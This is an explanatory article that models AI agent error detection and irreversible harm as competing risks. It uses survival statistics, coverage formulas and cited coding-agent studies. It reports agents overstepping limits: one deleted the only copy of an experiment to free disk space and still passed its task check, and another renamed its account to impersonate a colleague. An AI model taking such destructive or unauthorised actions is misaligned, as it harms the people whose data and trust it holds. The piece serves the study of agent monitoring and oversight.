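# Will an AI agent's error be caught before its damage is permanent? Modelling detection and harm as competing risks

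## Why catching an error is not enough

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. A task can take a few of these turns or hundreds. Agents make errors, and the people who run them rely on detectors such as error messages, automated tests, a second model that watches the first, and human reviewers. People usually rate a detector by the share of errors it catches. But an agent keeps acting after an error, and each new action can build on the mistake or carry it into systems where nobody can undo it, so it also matters how soon a detector catches the error. Engineers and medical statisticians have long had methods for problems like this, where either of two events could happen first.

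### A silent change of directory

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a terminal, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder in which the program git records a project's history. At step 2 the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed and printed nothing. Many terminal commands also print nothing when they succeed, and the agent assumed the move had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch in the repository, again saw no output, and settled on the wrong directory. It wrote page after page there, with no error on the screen, until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history and git returned the message "not a git repository".

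According to Zhao and colleagues, this run became unrecoverable at step 6. A detector that scans the output for error messages would have correctly flagged the failure at step 23. Its operator could count the run as a detected failure, even though the detection would have come too late to save it. A much cruder check, printing the current directory after every attempt to change it, could have exposed the mistake at step 3, three steps before the run was lost.

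"Lost" may overstate what happened, because Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they observed no recovery from it, which is weaker than showing that recovery was impossible. A person at the keyboard at step 23 might well have rescued the finished pages, though this agent did not.

A *trajectory*, or run, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations it receives on one task. A *step* is one action and its result, and it serves as the unit of time. The statistics do not require clock time, and *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) lists operating cycles, kilometres driven and crack length as measures of time that engineers use. An *error* is a wrong action or belief in a run. It does not always lead to failure, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one.

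The *time to detection*, T_d, runs from the error until the agent, a tool, a monitor or a person flags it. In the git run, T_d for the message scanner is 21 steps. The *time to harm*, T_h, runs from the error until its consequences become irreversible or spread beyond repair. In the same run, T_h is 4 steps if the dating above is right. The *point of no return* is the step after which nobody can undo the damage to the run or the outside world, which is step 6 in this case.

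The clocks for detection and harm both start at the error itself. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the cause of a failure, such as a wrong diagnosis that the agent adopts, from its symptom, such as a failing test many steps later. If the clocks started at the first symptom, the message scanner would get a perfect T_d of zero even though it detected the error too late to save the run.

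Shen and colleagues also give a reason to treat the two times as random. They restarted coding agents many times from intermediate steps of failed runs and counted how often the agents succeeded from each step. With the same model and the same history, some continuations solved the task and others did not. Measured this way, a point of no return is a step where the agent's chance of success has fallen close to zero and stays there. Steps 4 and 21 in the git run are therefore single random draws. Another attempt might have noticed the wrong directory at step 5, or passed the point of no return at step 3.

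### Hazard and survival

Statisticians describe a random waiting time with two linked functions (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, *Survival Analysis Part I*, 2003). The *survival function* is the probability that an event has not happened by a given time. The *hazard function* is the chance that the event happens in the next moment, given that it has not happened yet. For an agent, the next moment is the next step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same definition to the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode.

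Suppose two detectors each face 1,000 errors. The first, a patrol, re-examines the run at every step and has a 20% chance each time of flagging an error that is still there. The second, a gate, examines each action only once, in the step after it, and flags 60% of the errors.

| Steps after the error | Patrol: hazard of detection | Patrol: errors still unflagged | Gate: hazard of detection | Gate: errors still unflagged |
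|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 800 | 60% | 400 |
| 2 | 20% | 640 | 0% | 400 |
| 3 | 20% | 512 | 0% | 400 |
| 4 | 20% | 410 | 0% | 400 |
| 5 | 20% | 328 | 0% | 400 |
| 20 | 20% | 12 | 0% | 400 |

Dividing the columns of unflagged errors by 1,000 gives the survival functions. The patrol's hazard stays at 20% per step, but it flags 200 errors in the first step, 160 in the second and 128 in the third because fewer unflagged errors remain each time. The chance that an error is still unflagged after three steps is the product of its chances of getting through each one, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Clark and colleagues do the same with a lung cancer trial, multiplying the chance of going 36 days without a relapse by the chance of then reaching day 45 without one.

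The word "survival" can mislead here. In the table, it means that an error is still undetected, so a high value is bad. Harm also has a survival function, which is the probability that the damage is still repairable, so a high value is good. The hazard of harm is the chance that the damage becomes permanent at the next step, given that it is still repairable. This hazard may be near zero while an agent edits a draft and jump when the agent sends the email.

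### Flagged eventually, or flagged in time

The *eventual detection probability*, written with a small c, is the share of errors a detector would flag if it had unlimited time and no harm intervened. For the patrol c is 100%, since a steady 20% chance gets every error in the end. For the gate it is 60%. *Effective coverage*, with a capital C, is the probability that detection comes before harm:

C = P(T_d < T_h)

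Suppose every error does its permanent damage at the fourth step after it, as in the git run, so that a flag is useful only if it comes by the third. The patrol has flagged 488 errors by then and the gate 600, so the gate catches more in time, even though it catches fewer in the end. If the damage came at the sixth step instead, the patrol would have flagged 672 in time and the gate still 600, and the ranking would reverse. Effective coverage therefore depends on more than the detector, and it makes little sense to quote a value of C for a monitor without specifying the errors and the environment it faces.

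Spacecraft engineers also distinguish between detecting a failure and responding to it in time. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, counts a failure as covered if a mechanism could detect it even in theory, and treats whether the response works as a separate question. According to the paper, that depends largely on a "race condition" between the effects of the failure and the response to it. The time counted in this race includes detection, diagnosis, deciding what to do, and the response itself. NASA's software engineering handbook acknowledges that engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that even when they do, a design cannot ensure recovery.

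So C is an upper limit on what detection can save, and the true figure may be well below it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of 95 failed runs, but no response removed the faulty state. This shows that errors are commonly flagged without being fixed. It cannot be used to estimate how often flags help, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes most of the runs that a flag rescued.

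### How an episode can end

An episode is the stretch that begins with an error. Statisticians speak of *competing risks* when several events could end an episode and only the first is observed. Lindqvist traces the idea to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from other causes of death. In an example from Lindqvist that is close to the agent's case, a machine part will break at some unknown time unless a maintenance crew gets to it first. The crew watches the part for signs of wear, so the time of maintenance and the time of failure are dependent. For agents, the times of detection and harm are likely to be somewhat dependent too. An obvious error prompts a check and may also stop the agent from building on it, whereas a silent one, like the failed change of directory, lengthens T_d and makes the agent more likely to carry on.

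For an agent's error there are four endings to keep apart:

- **Detected first.** The flag comes while repair is still possible. This is the only ending that counts towards C.
- **Harmed first.** The damage is permanent before any flag, and a later flag does not change the classification. The git run belongs here. So does a run in Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, in which an agent short of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find and destroyed the only copy of an experiment, weeks of computation. The task's own check scored that run as solved. Error and harm fell in the same step, which makes T_h zero, and a detector that acts only after the fact loses such a race every time.
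- **Corrected or harmless without detection.** A later step happens to offset the error, or nothing ever depended on it.
- **Run over with neither event.** The agent stops or exhausts its budget while the error is unflagged and still repairable. This is *censoring*, the end of observation before either event has happened. Clark and colleagues have the same situation with a patient who is still free of relapse when a trial closes: the relapse, if there is to be one, lies somewhere beyond the last visit.

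It is hard to say how common undetected but harmless errors are. Rahman and colleagues report that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time. They attribute the recoveries to failing tests and error traces, which revealed mistakes the agents had missed in their reasoning. Under the definition of T_d used here, a failing test is a detection by a tool, so many of those runs count as "detected first" rather than undetected but harmless.

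Some errors come to nothing and others are unresolved when the run stops, so one minus C, the probability that an error is caught in time, is not the probability of harm. Suppose that of 100 errors, a monitor catches 50 in time, 20 do permanent damage first, 25 come to nothing and 5 are unresolved. C is then between 50% and 55%, depending on how the unresolved errors would have ended. The observed rate of harm is 20%, so counting all 50 uncaught errors as harmful would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

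Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models completion, safe stopping and an action outside the permitted scope as competing hazards in an agent run. The model treats a run that uses up its budget as censored. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. Bouke also distinguishes monitors that can stop a run, which compete with the harm and change what happens next, from monitors that only observe, which may record the run very well but do not compete with the harm.

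### What the model is for

The simplest use of C is to compare detectors before paying for them. Johnson and colleagues made a similar comparison for NASA's Space Launch System rocket. They calculated the value of the abort trigger with and without algorithms that screen out faulty sensors, and found that some of the algorithms had high value and others less. They also counted each detector's false alarms against it, since a false alarm can abort a healthy mission. C doesn't include false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every step would score very well on it. Any comparison of detectors therefore has to account for false alarms as well as C.

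The model also helps operators decide where to put checks. In the git run, checking the current directory is very useful at step 3 but, according to Zhao and colleagues' timeline, useless at step 10, even though the command is the same. For the deleted experiment, a check is useful only before the action. An operator who can run only ten checks in a hundred steps has to guess where the hazard of harm is about to rise, and spacing the checks evenly is unlikely to be the best guess.

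If a vendor reports that a monitor catches 90% of agent errors, a buyer would want to know the point from which detection time was measured, how quickly errors become permanent in the buyer's intended tasks, and whether the monitor read the run as it unfolded or afterwards. The last point is easy to miss because many tests give the judge a finished transcript. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models this way, and none located the first mistake in more than a third of the software and computer-use runs. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can find an error, but it does not measure T_d. A judge that reads only finished runs could find every error in them and still have an effective coverage of zero for any harm done before the run ended.

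## Defining the error, its detection and the point of no return

Two people can agree on everything that happened in an agent's run and still disagree about whether a detector was in time, if they place the error at different steps. In one of the runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, a coding agent had to repair a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Of 32 fresh continuations from the end of step 5, 9 solved the task. At step 6 the agent looked for the fault in the wrong part of the program, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. A person with a software-engineering background, who read the transcript without knowing the outcome, placed the first mistake at step 20. If a monitor had flagged the wrong idea at step 21, its delay would have been one step counted from step 20, but 15 steps counted from step 6, when the task was already lost.

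Before measuring anything, an operator therefore has to define where the error begins, what counts as detecting it, which loss counts as harm, and what unit to count time in.

### Where the error begins

One candidate for the error is the agent's *first mistake*. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit itself to something, so passively reading a file does not qualify. The step must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. It must also send the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, but they do count runs in which the agent offsets a mistake and succeeds. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which step was the first error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

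Another candidate is the *decisive error*, which *CORRECT* (2025) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) both define as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The second paper's test is to keep the run unchanged up to that step, replace the action with the ideal one, and let the agents continue. This requires someone who knows the ideal action. It also requires more than one re-run, because agents behave randomly and the same agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Sometimes no such step exists. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs, and if only one of the two faults is corrected, the run may still fail.

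Using the decisive error to estimate effective coverage has a worse drawback, because only failed runs contain one. If a monitor catches an error at once and the agent repairs it, the run succeeds and the detector's success is left out of the data. Annotators can mark a first mistake in successful runs too, which makes it the better default even though it depends on someone's judgment.

Recording one error with one starting step doesn't suit every run. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. For these, an annotator can open a separate record for each error or give the start as a range of steps. Even in clearer cases, the start is uncertain by a few steps. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest faulty step they could find with the decisive step marked by human annotators in 88 runs. The two coincided in 40 runs. The faulty step came earlier in 37,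 by a median of three steps, and later in 11. An uncertainty of three steps matters little if the damage takes fifty steps to become permanent, but in the git run it took four.

A third option is to start the clock where the agent's chance of success drops. This requires measuring that chance, as described in the sections on prefix values below.

### What counts as detection

Wang and colleagues recorded whether evidence against each error appeared and how the agents responded to it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 26, an agent at least acknowledged the evidence, and in 7 an agent acted on it. The detection rate is therefore 72%, 27% or 7%, depending on the definition. A language model wrote these records without a human check, and the sample again contains only failures, but the percentages show how much a vendor could raise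 its reported detection rate by choosing the definition.

T_d, as defined earlier, ends when someone or something *flags* the error. This definition needs a rule for vague remarks, because in 14 of the runs an agent voiced doubt, for instance with "please verify", and nobody followed it up. A sensible rule is to count a remark as a flag only if it identifies the wrong action or belief precisely enough for someone to act on it.

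The other two times are still worth recording. A detector that relies on evidence of the error cannot succeed before the step at which that evidence first appears. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error entered, so a perfect reader would have had a T_d of zero. The step at which somebody acts on the flag shows how much of the remaining time the response used.

### Which loss counts as harm

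An error can make the agent fail its task, change the outside world in a way nobody can reverse, or spread to places the operator cannot clean up. Each of these losses needs to be timed separately. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that the first two differ because an operator can always roll back the agent's beliefs by truncating its history, but can only partly roll back its effects on the outside world.

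For outside changes, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
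| R4, irreversible | A disclosure, or a loss that nobody can recover or make good |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody saved it in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Because of the last condition, other people can bring about the point of no return while the agent does nothing. For example, a public message becomes harder to take back once someone reads it. In tests with files that another writer had edited after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time. Merging the two versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the procedure did not change the file and left the decision to a person.

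It is hard to tell the class from a tool's name. Closing a browser tab lost an unsaved plain-text draft in Safari, while Chromium and Firefox could restore it. Classification also involves judgment. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI help and gave the same rating in only 75 cases. R4 clearly counts as harm, but whether R3 counts depends on how soon the person who could help would arrive.

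Of the losses, spread is the hardest to assign a time to. Rahman and colleagues found that a software agent's next step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one, so errors often lead to more errors. Spread becomes harm in the sense of T_h when an error reaches a place the operator cannot clean up, such as a memory store from which other agents have already read. Before then, the operator may still be able to discard everything affected. The operator has to specify in advance which places count.

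Judging a run by its task or by outside damage can reverse the verdict. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or third-party system, yet every task failed. Conversely, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment passed its test after doing permanent damage, and the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues found irreversible actions in other solved runs. An operator whose agent works in a disposable copy of a repository may care only about the task, but one who gives an agent access to a live database needs a second value of C for outside damage.

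### Steps, seconds or committed actions

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls such changes external commitments. Its examples are issuing a payment, sending a message and deleting a file.

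C depends only on which event comes first, so in a fully recorded run the clock can count either steps or seconds. The unit matters when someone applies a result to another setting. At this run's pace, the agent takes about 22 more actions in the five minutes a reviewer may need to answer, and a faster agent would take more. Counting committed actions works well for outside damage, because only those actions can cause it. It is too coarse for other purposes, since dozens of steps can pass between two commitments, and detection and harm may have the same count.

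Steps are a reasonable default unit of time, provided the log also records the clock time and marks each committed action. If the flag and the harm fall in the same step, the detection counts as too late unless the detector can block the action before it takes effect.

### Measuring where a task is lost

Labels of the point of no return usually come from someone reading a finished run. Shen and colleagues measure it instead, for the loss of the task. Their *prefix value* is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point:

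V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, with B − t steps left)

Here h_t is the history up to step t (the task and every action and observation so far), and B is the total number of steps the agent may take. V starts at the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task and ends at zero if the run fails. Plotting V against t gives a *V-curve*. For a failed run, the drops along the curve minus any rises equal the initial pass rate.

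The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, as the agent, with a limit of 100 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a repair works. Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each. The agent always succeeded on 77 of them and always failed on 28. They took their failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, which the agent could solve but not reliably.

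For each failed run, they replay the recorded commands in a fresh container, a sealed-off computing environment, and discard the run if any output or changed file differs from the recording. They save a snapshot every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 steps after that. From each snapshot, they give the agent its own history and let it continue eight times with new random seeds. They estimate V as the share of these continuations that pass the tests. Where neighbouring estimates differ by 0.25 or more, they estimate V at the steps in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then increase the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.

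Eight failures in a row don't prove that a task is lost. An agent with a 25% chance of success would fail eight times running about one time in ten. Shen and colleagues therefore run more continuations, up to 24, from the first snapshot without a success, and calculate a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on V. They certify a *point of no return* if the bound is below 0.15. With no successes in 24 continuations the bound is 0.10, but a single success puts it above 0.15. They then search backwards for the earliest step that meets this criterion.

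So "certified" means that the chance of escape is probably below 15%, but escape is still possible. The study reports that the largest drop in V comes after the certified point on 4 of the 47 curves, in one case 35 steps after it. On those runs, V apparently still had a little further to fall at the certified point.

### A worked curve, and two ways of failing

In a hypothetical case, an agent with a budget of 60 steps has to correct wrong times in a booking program and then email the affected customers. The times are wrong because of how the program stores dates. The run fails, and an operator restarts it with a dummy mail server in place of the real one.

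| After step | What the agent has just done | Successes | Estimate of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Reproduced the bug | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 8 | Read the code that stores dates | 20 of 32 | 0.63 |
| 9 | Blamed the time-zone library | 6 of 32 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Searched the library | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 14 | Planned a change to its settings | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |
| 15 | Made the change | 0 of 24 | 0 |
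| 20 | Emailed the customers | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| 30 | Stopped, with tests failing | – | 0 |

The agent loses 0.44 of its original 0.63, or 70%, at step 9. The certified point of no return is step 15, so T_h for the task is 6 steps.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if the largest drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, as it does here. Otherwise they call it *erosion*. If V had instead fallen by 0.125 at each of five steps spread over the run, it would have ended at the same value, but no step would have accounted for more than a fifth of the loss.

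Erosions were more common than cliffs, making up 30 of the main agent's 47 curves and 40 of the 60 curves from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The rest were cliffs. The true share of cliffs may be somewhat higher, because in a trial on simulated curves the method recognised only 79% of the simplest cliffs but mistook just 1% of erosions for cliffs.

The shape of the decline affects how long a detector has to catch the error. The point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the largest drop on cliffs, and 13 steps after it on erosions. An erosion therefore leaves more time for a warning, but gives a monitor a less distinct change to detect.

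### How labels compare with the curves

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in the same 47 runs, using the instructions Rahman and colleagues wrote for their benchmark. They also had one person label 30 of the runs. The *decisive interval* in the table is where the curve drops most, narrowed to a single step on most curves.

| Where the label fell | Four judge models, 47 runs | One person, 30 runs |
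|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive interval | 67 | 3 |
| Inside it | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| All labels | 162 | 23 |
| Answered "no mistake" | 26 | 7 |

The score of 7 hits out of 162 makes the judges look worse than it should. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time, so the step the judges were scored against is itself uncertain. Two of the judges also gave the same answer on 52 of 57 transcripts, so the judges are not fully independent.

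The instructions also called for a step that was wrong on the evidence, while a V-curve registers a step that was worse than this agent's usual behaviour at that point. If an agent makes the same mistake in nearly every continuation, V is already low beforehand and hardly moves at the mistake. Such a step can be a real error, and a monitor should flag it. This may explain some of the 67 early labels and some of the labelled steps at which V did not fall. V did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested directly, or at 5 of 10 for the human annotator.

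The labels that fall after the point of no return, about a quarter of the judges' and 10 of the person's 23, are harder to excuse. If the clock started at one of these labels, harm would come before the error and T_h would be negative. Anyone who starts the clock at first-mistake labels should expect some of these. Deleting them would remove episodes in which harm came early and make C look better than it is.

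### What a curve costs and where it applies

A curve took 331 continuations on average, of which about 55 served only to test the judges' labels. Without those, measuring a hundred failed runs would still take more than 27,000 continuations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulated robot with only four continuations per tested moment, or about 69 per failed run. It places the point of no return at the earliest tested moment after which every estimated success rate is at most 0.1, which with four continuations means no successes. By the formula that Shen and colleagues use, zero successes out of four is compatible with a true success rate of up to 40%, so a single test is weak evidence, although a long series of them is stronger.

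The evidence on coding agents comes from two open-weight models of one family, using the same software on one set of tasks. Replay failed for about a quarter of the recorded runs, usually because a command printed something different the second time. A task can also be "lost" because the agent runs out of steps. The main agent used up its remaining steps in 31% of its continuations, and the smaller one did so in 58%. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent its full step budget again in ten runs, the largest drop moved later in four of them.

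The method also shows only when the task was lost, and only for the agent that was running. Restarts in a sealed container cannot show when a customer reads an email, so for damage outside the container the operator has to go through the committed actions and judge each one.

### A record sheet for one error

Wang and colleagues' record has 38 fields, and each step number must refer to a place in the log that a reader can check. The shorter sheet below covers what is needed for the race model. Its entries describe the booking run, with an added monitor that could write to a log but not stop the agent. The monitor flagged the wrong diagnosis at step 17, two steps too late to save the task but three steps before the email went out. The flag therefore counts as a failure when timed against the task and a success when timed against the email, although the customers still received the wrong times.

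| Field | Entry for the booking run |
|---|---|
| Agent, task and step budget | Coding agent; correct booking times and notify customers; 60 steps |
| Error | Belief that the time-zone library is at fault |
| Start, and rule used | Step 9; first mistake, confirmed by a drop in V |
| Other plausible starts | None |
| Evidence first available | Step 8, in the code that stores dates |
| First flag, and by whom | Step 17, by the monitor |
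| First response, and whether it removed the error | None |
| Task lost, and basis | Step 15; no success in 24 restarts |
| Outside change, and class | Step 20; email with wrong times; R4 |
| Spread past the agreed border | None before step 20, then customers' inboxes |
| Committed external actions | One, at step 20 |
| Clock times | Error 10:02, flag 10:04, email 10:05 |
| End of observation, and reason | Step 30; the agent stopped |
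| Final test | Failed |
| T_d | 8 steps |
| T_h for the task, and ending | 6 steps; harmed first |
| T_h for outside damage, and ending | 11 steps; detected first |

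## Calculating the probability that detection comes first

A record sheet shows whether detection or harm came first in one case. To predict how often detection will come first in future, an operator needs the distributions of T_d and T_h and a way to combine them.

### From two waiting times to one probability

Consider the moment t minutes after an error. Detection wins at that moment if the flag arrives then and the damage is still repairable. The *density* f_d(t) describes how likely the flag is to arrive around t. Multiplying it by the survival function of harm, S_h(t), and adding up over every moment gives effective coverage:

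C = ∫ f_d(t) S_h(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

The multiplication is valid only if T_d and T_h are independent, meaning that knowing when an error will be flagged doesn't help predict when its harm will become permanent. Lindqvist gives a version that doesn't need this assumption. It multiplies the hazard of detection, measured among errors that are still unflagged and repairable, by the probability that neither event has happened yet. This version describes which event comes first under the present monitor. Predicting the effect of a faster monitor still requires an assumption about how T_d and T_h depend on each other, which we can't confirm from a log that records only the first event for each error.

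The integral is easy when both hazards are constant. With a detection rate δ and a harm rate μ, the density of detection is δe^(−δt) and the survival function of harm is e^(−μt). Their product is δe^(−(δ+μ)t), and adding it up over all t gives

C = δ / (δ + μ)

Suppose an agent takes one step a minute, a monitor flags errors at a rate of 0.2 per minute, and harm arrives at a rate of 0.1 per minute. The probability that detection comes first, C, is 0.2/0.3, or 0.667. Detection alone would take 5 minutes on average and harm alone would take 10, yet harm still comes first a third of the time. For detection to come first 90% of the time, its rate would have to be nine times the rate of harm, and for 99% it would have to be ninety-nine times. C depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so if the agent works twice as fast and harm also comes twice as fast, but the monitor's rate stays the same,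 C falls to 0.5.

If detection and permanent harm both occur at constant rates, detection should come first in the same share of cases whether they end early or late. An operator can check this, and if most early cases end in detection and most late ones in permanent harm, the formula does not apply.

Many detectors will never notice some errors at all. If a detector can flag only a share c of them, and flags those at rate δ, then

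C = c × δ / (δ + μ)

C cannot exceed c, however fast the detector is. With c at 0.5 and the rates above, C is 0.33, the same as for a monitor that could flag every error but at a quarter of the speed.

Sometimes the harm comes at a known time, for instance when a program sends out a batch of emails on the hour. The survival function of harm is then 1 until the deadline D and 0 afterwards, and C is simply the probability of detection by the deadline. For a constant detection rate this is

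C = c × (1 − e^(−δD))

With a deadline of 10 minutes, δ at 0.2 and c at 1, C is 0.865. In the earlier example harm also took 10 minutes on average, but C was only 0.667, because harm at a constant rate often happens in the first few minutes. The average time to harm is therefore not enough to calculate C.

### Why the order within a step matters

Agents act in turns, so a check comes either before an action takes effect or after it. Suppose each round contains one check, with a 0.5 chance of flagging the error, and one action, with a 0.1 chance of making the damage permanent. The table tracks 10,000 errors with the check first and with the action first.

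| Round | Check first: flagged | Check first: harmed | Action first: flagged | Action first: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 225 | 2,025 | 450 |
| All later rounds | 1,841 | 184 | 1,657 | 368 |
| Total | 9,091 | 909 | 8,182 | 1,818 |

C is 0.909 if the check precedes the action and 0.818 if it follows. If q is the chance of detection per round and m the chance of harm, the formulas are:

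- **Check first:** C = q / (q + m − qm)
- **Action first:** C = q(1 − m) / (q + m − qm)

The denominator is the chance that at least one of the two events happens in a round. Checking first gives the higher value of C and halves the number of harmful errors, because each error has to get past one more check before it can do damage. In general, moving the check ahead of the action multiplies the uncaught share by 1 − q. A check that catches 90% of errors each time would therefore let through a tenth as many if it could block the action instead of running after it.

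Putting 0.5 and 0.1 into the formula for continuous time gives 0.833, which is wrong for both orders. When the chances per step are small, the difference hardly matters. At 0.05 and 0.01, the two orders give 0.840 and 0.832.

A deadline measured in steps works the same way. If k checks happen before the damage, C = c × (1 − (1 − q)^k). The patrol described earlier gets three checks when the damage comes at the fourth step. If it could also inspect and block the fourth action, C would rise from 48.8% to 59.0%.

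### From one error to a whole run

A long run gives an agent many chances to make an error. If each step introduces one with probability λ, and a share 1 − C of errors escape, then each step starts an uncaught harm with probability λ(1 − C). The chance that none of n steps does so is (1 − λ(1 − C))^n, which is close to

P(no uncaught harm in n steps) ≈ exp(−λ(1 − C)n)

The table uses an error rate of 0.02 per step, or two errors per hundred steps on average.

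| Effective coverage C | Chance of no uncaught harm in 100 steps | Run length at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 35 steps |
| 0.33 | 0.26 | 52 steps |
| 0.667 | 0.51 | 104 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 347 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 693 steps |

The top row matches a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) for the longest task a model can finish with a given probability if a single error ruins the task. Coverage, C, multiplies that length by 1/(1 − C). Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore doubles the longest run an operator can risk, although it may look like a small improvement in the monitor.

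The formula treats every undetected error as harmful. If some undetected errors cause no harm, the formula should use the probability that harm comes first instead of 1 − C. If that probability is 0.2 and C is 0.5, the chance of completing 100 steps without harm is 0.67, whereas using 1 − C would give 0.37.

It also assumes that a flag leads to immediate and complete repair. If repair takes time or fails, the true figure is lower.

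A third assumption is that every race runs to its end, even if the error occurs in the last step. With constant rates, a race lasts 1/(δ + μ) steps on average. At 0.2 and 0.1 this is 3.3 steps, and only about 3% of the errors in a 100-step run are still unresolved when it stops. If both rates were ten times lower, C would still be 0.667, but about 32% would be unresolved. The chance of avoiding harm by step 100 would be 0.63 instead of 0.51. This is a real improvement only if the danger ends with the run, and a wrong email can still do damage after the agent and its monitor have stopped.

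Finally, the formula uses one error rate, λ, for all steps and all runs. If the rate changes predictably during a run, the formula still works when λ is the average over the full length, but measuring λ only on short runs can give the wrong average. For example, if the rate is 0.01 for the first 50 steps and 0.03 for the next 50, an operator who tests only 50-step runs would predict a 0.72 chance of no harm in 100 steps at C = 0.667, when the true chance is 0.51. If the rate instead differs between runs, the formula underestimates the chance of no harm. If half the tasks produce no errors and the other half produce them at 0.04 per step, the average is again 0.02, but the overall chance of no harm rises to 0.63 because the harms are concentrated in the difficult half.

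### Do error rates rise or fall during a run?

Some of the best-known evidence comes from METR, which tests AI models on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs for them. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard of failure could explain how success declines on longer tasks. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate would halve again with each further half-life. Ord changed his position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a more flexible curve fitted every model's results best with a hazard that fell during the task. This suggested that an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later.

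Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a high constant hazard and half have a low one. Once the tasks are long enough, agents fail nearly all of the harder half, so lengthening the tasks further adds failures mostly from the easier half. The overall curve then flattens as if the hazard were falling, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

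Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as a single run of a 60-minute task. The matching single task is longer than 60 minutes if the hazard falls and shorter if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, the test indicated a rise for all five leading models, even when it compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, it indicated a rise for three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison, but for none of ten when the analysis used only tasks whose human times came from actual trials.

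The case against a falling hazard is therefore stronger than the case for a rising one. Reading the result as a change within a task also assumes that a 60-minute task is like a 30-minute task that continues for longer. But difficulty for agents may grow faster than the time people need. METR's data also record failed tasks rather than errors, so a change in the hazard of failure could come from λ, C, or both.

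Experiments that score every step measure errors more directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. The models were given the plan and all the information they needed, but their accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose, and it was somewhat below its starting value even when the history was entirely correct. So a longer history lowered accuracy, but the model's own earlier mistakes lowered it more. Models that reason before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

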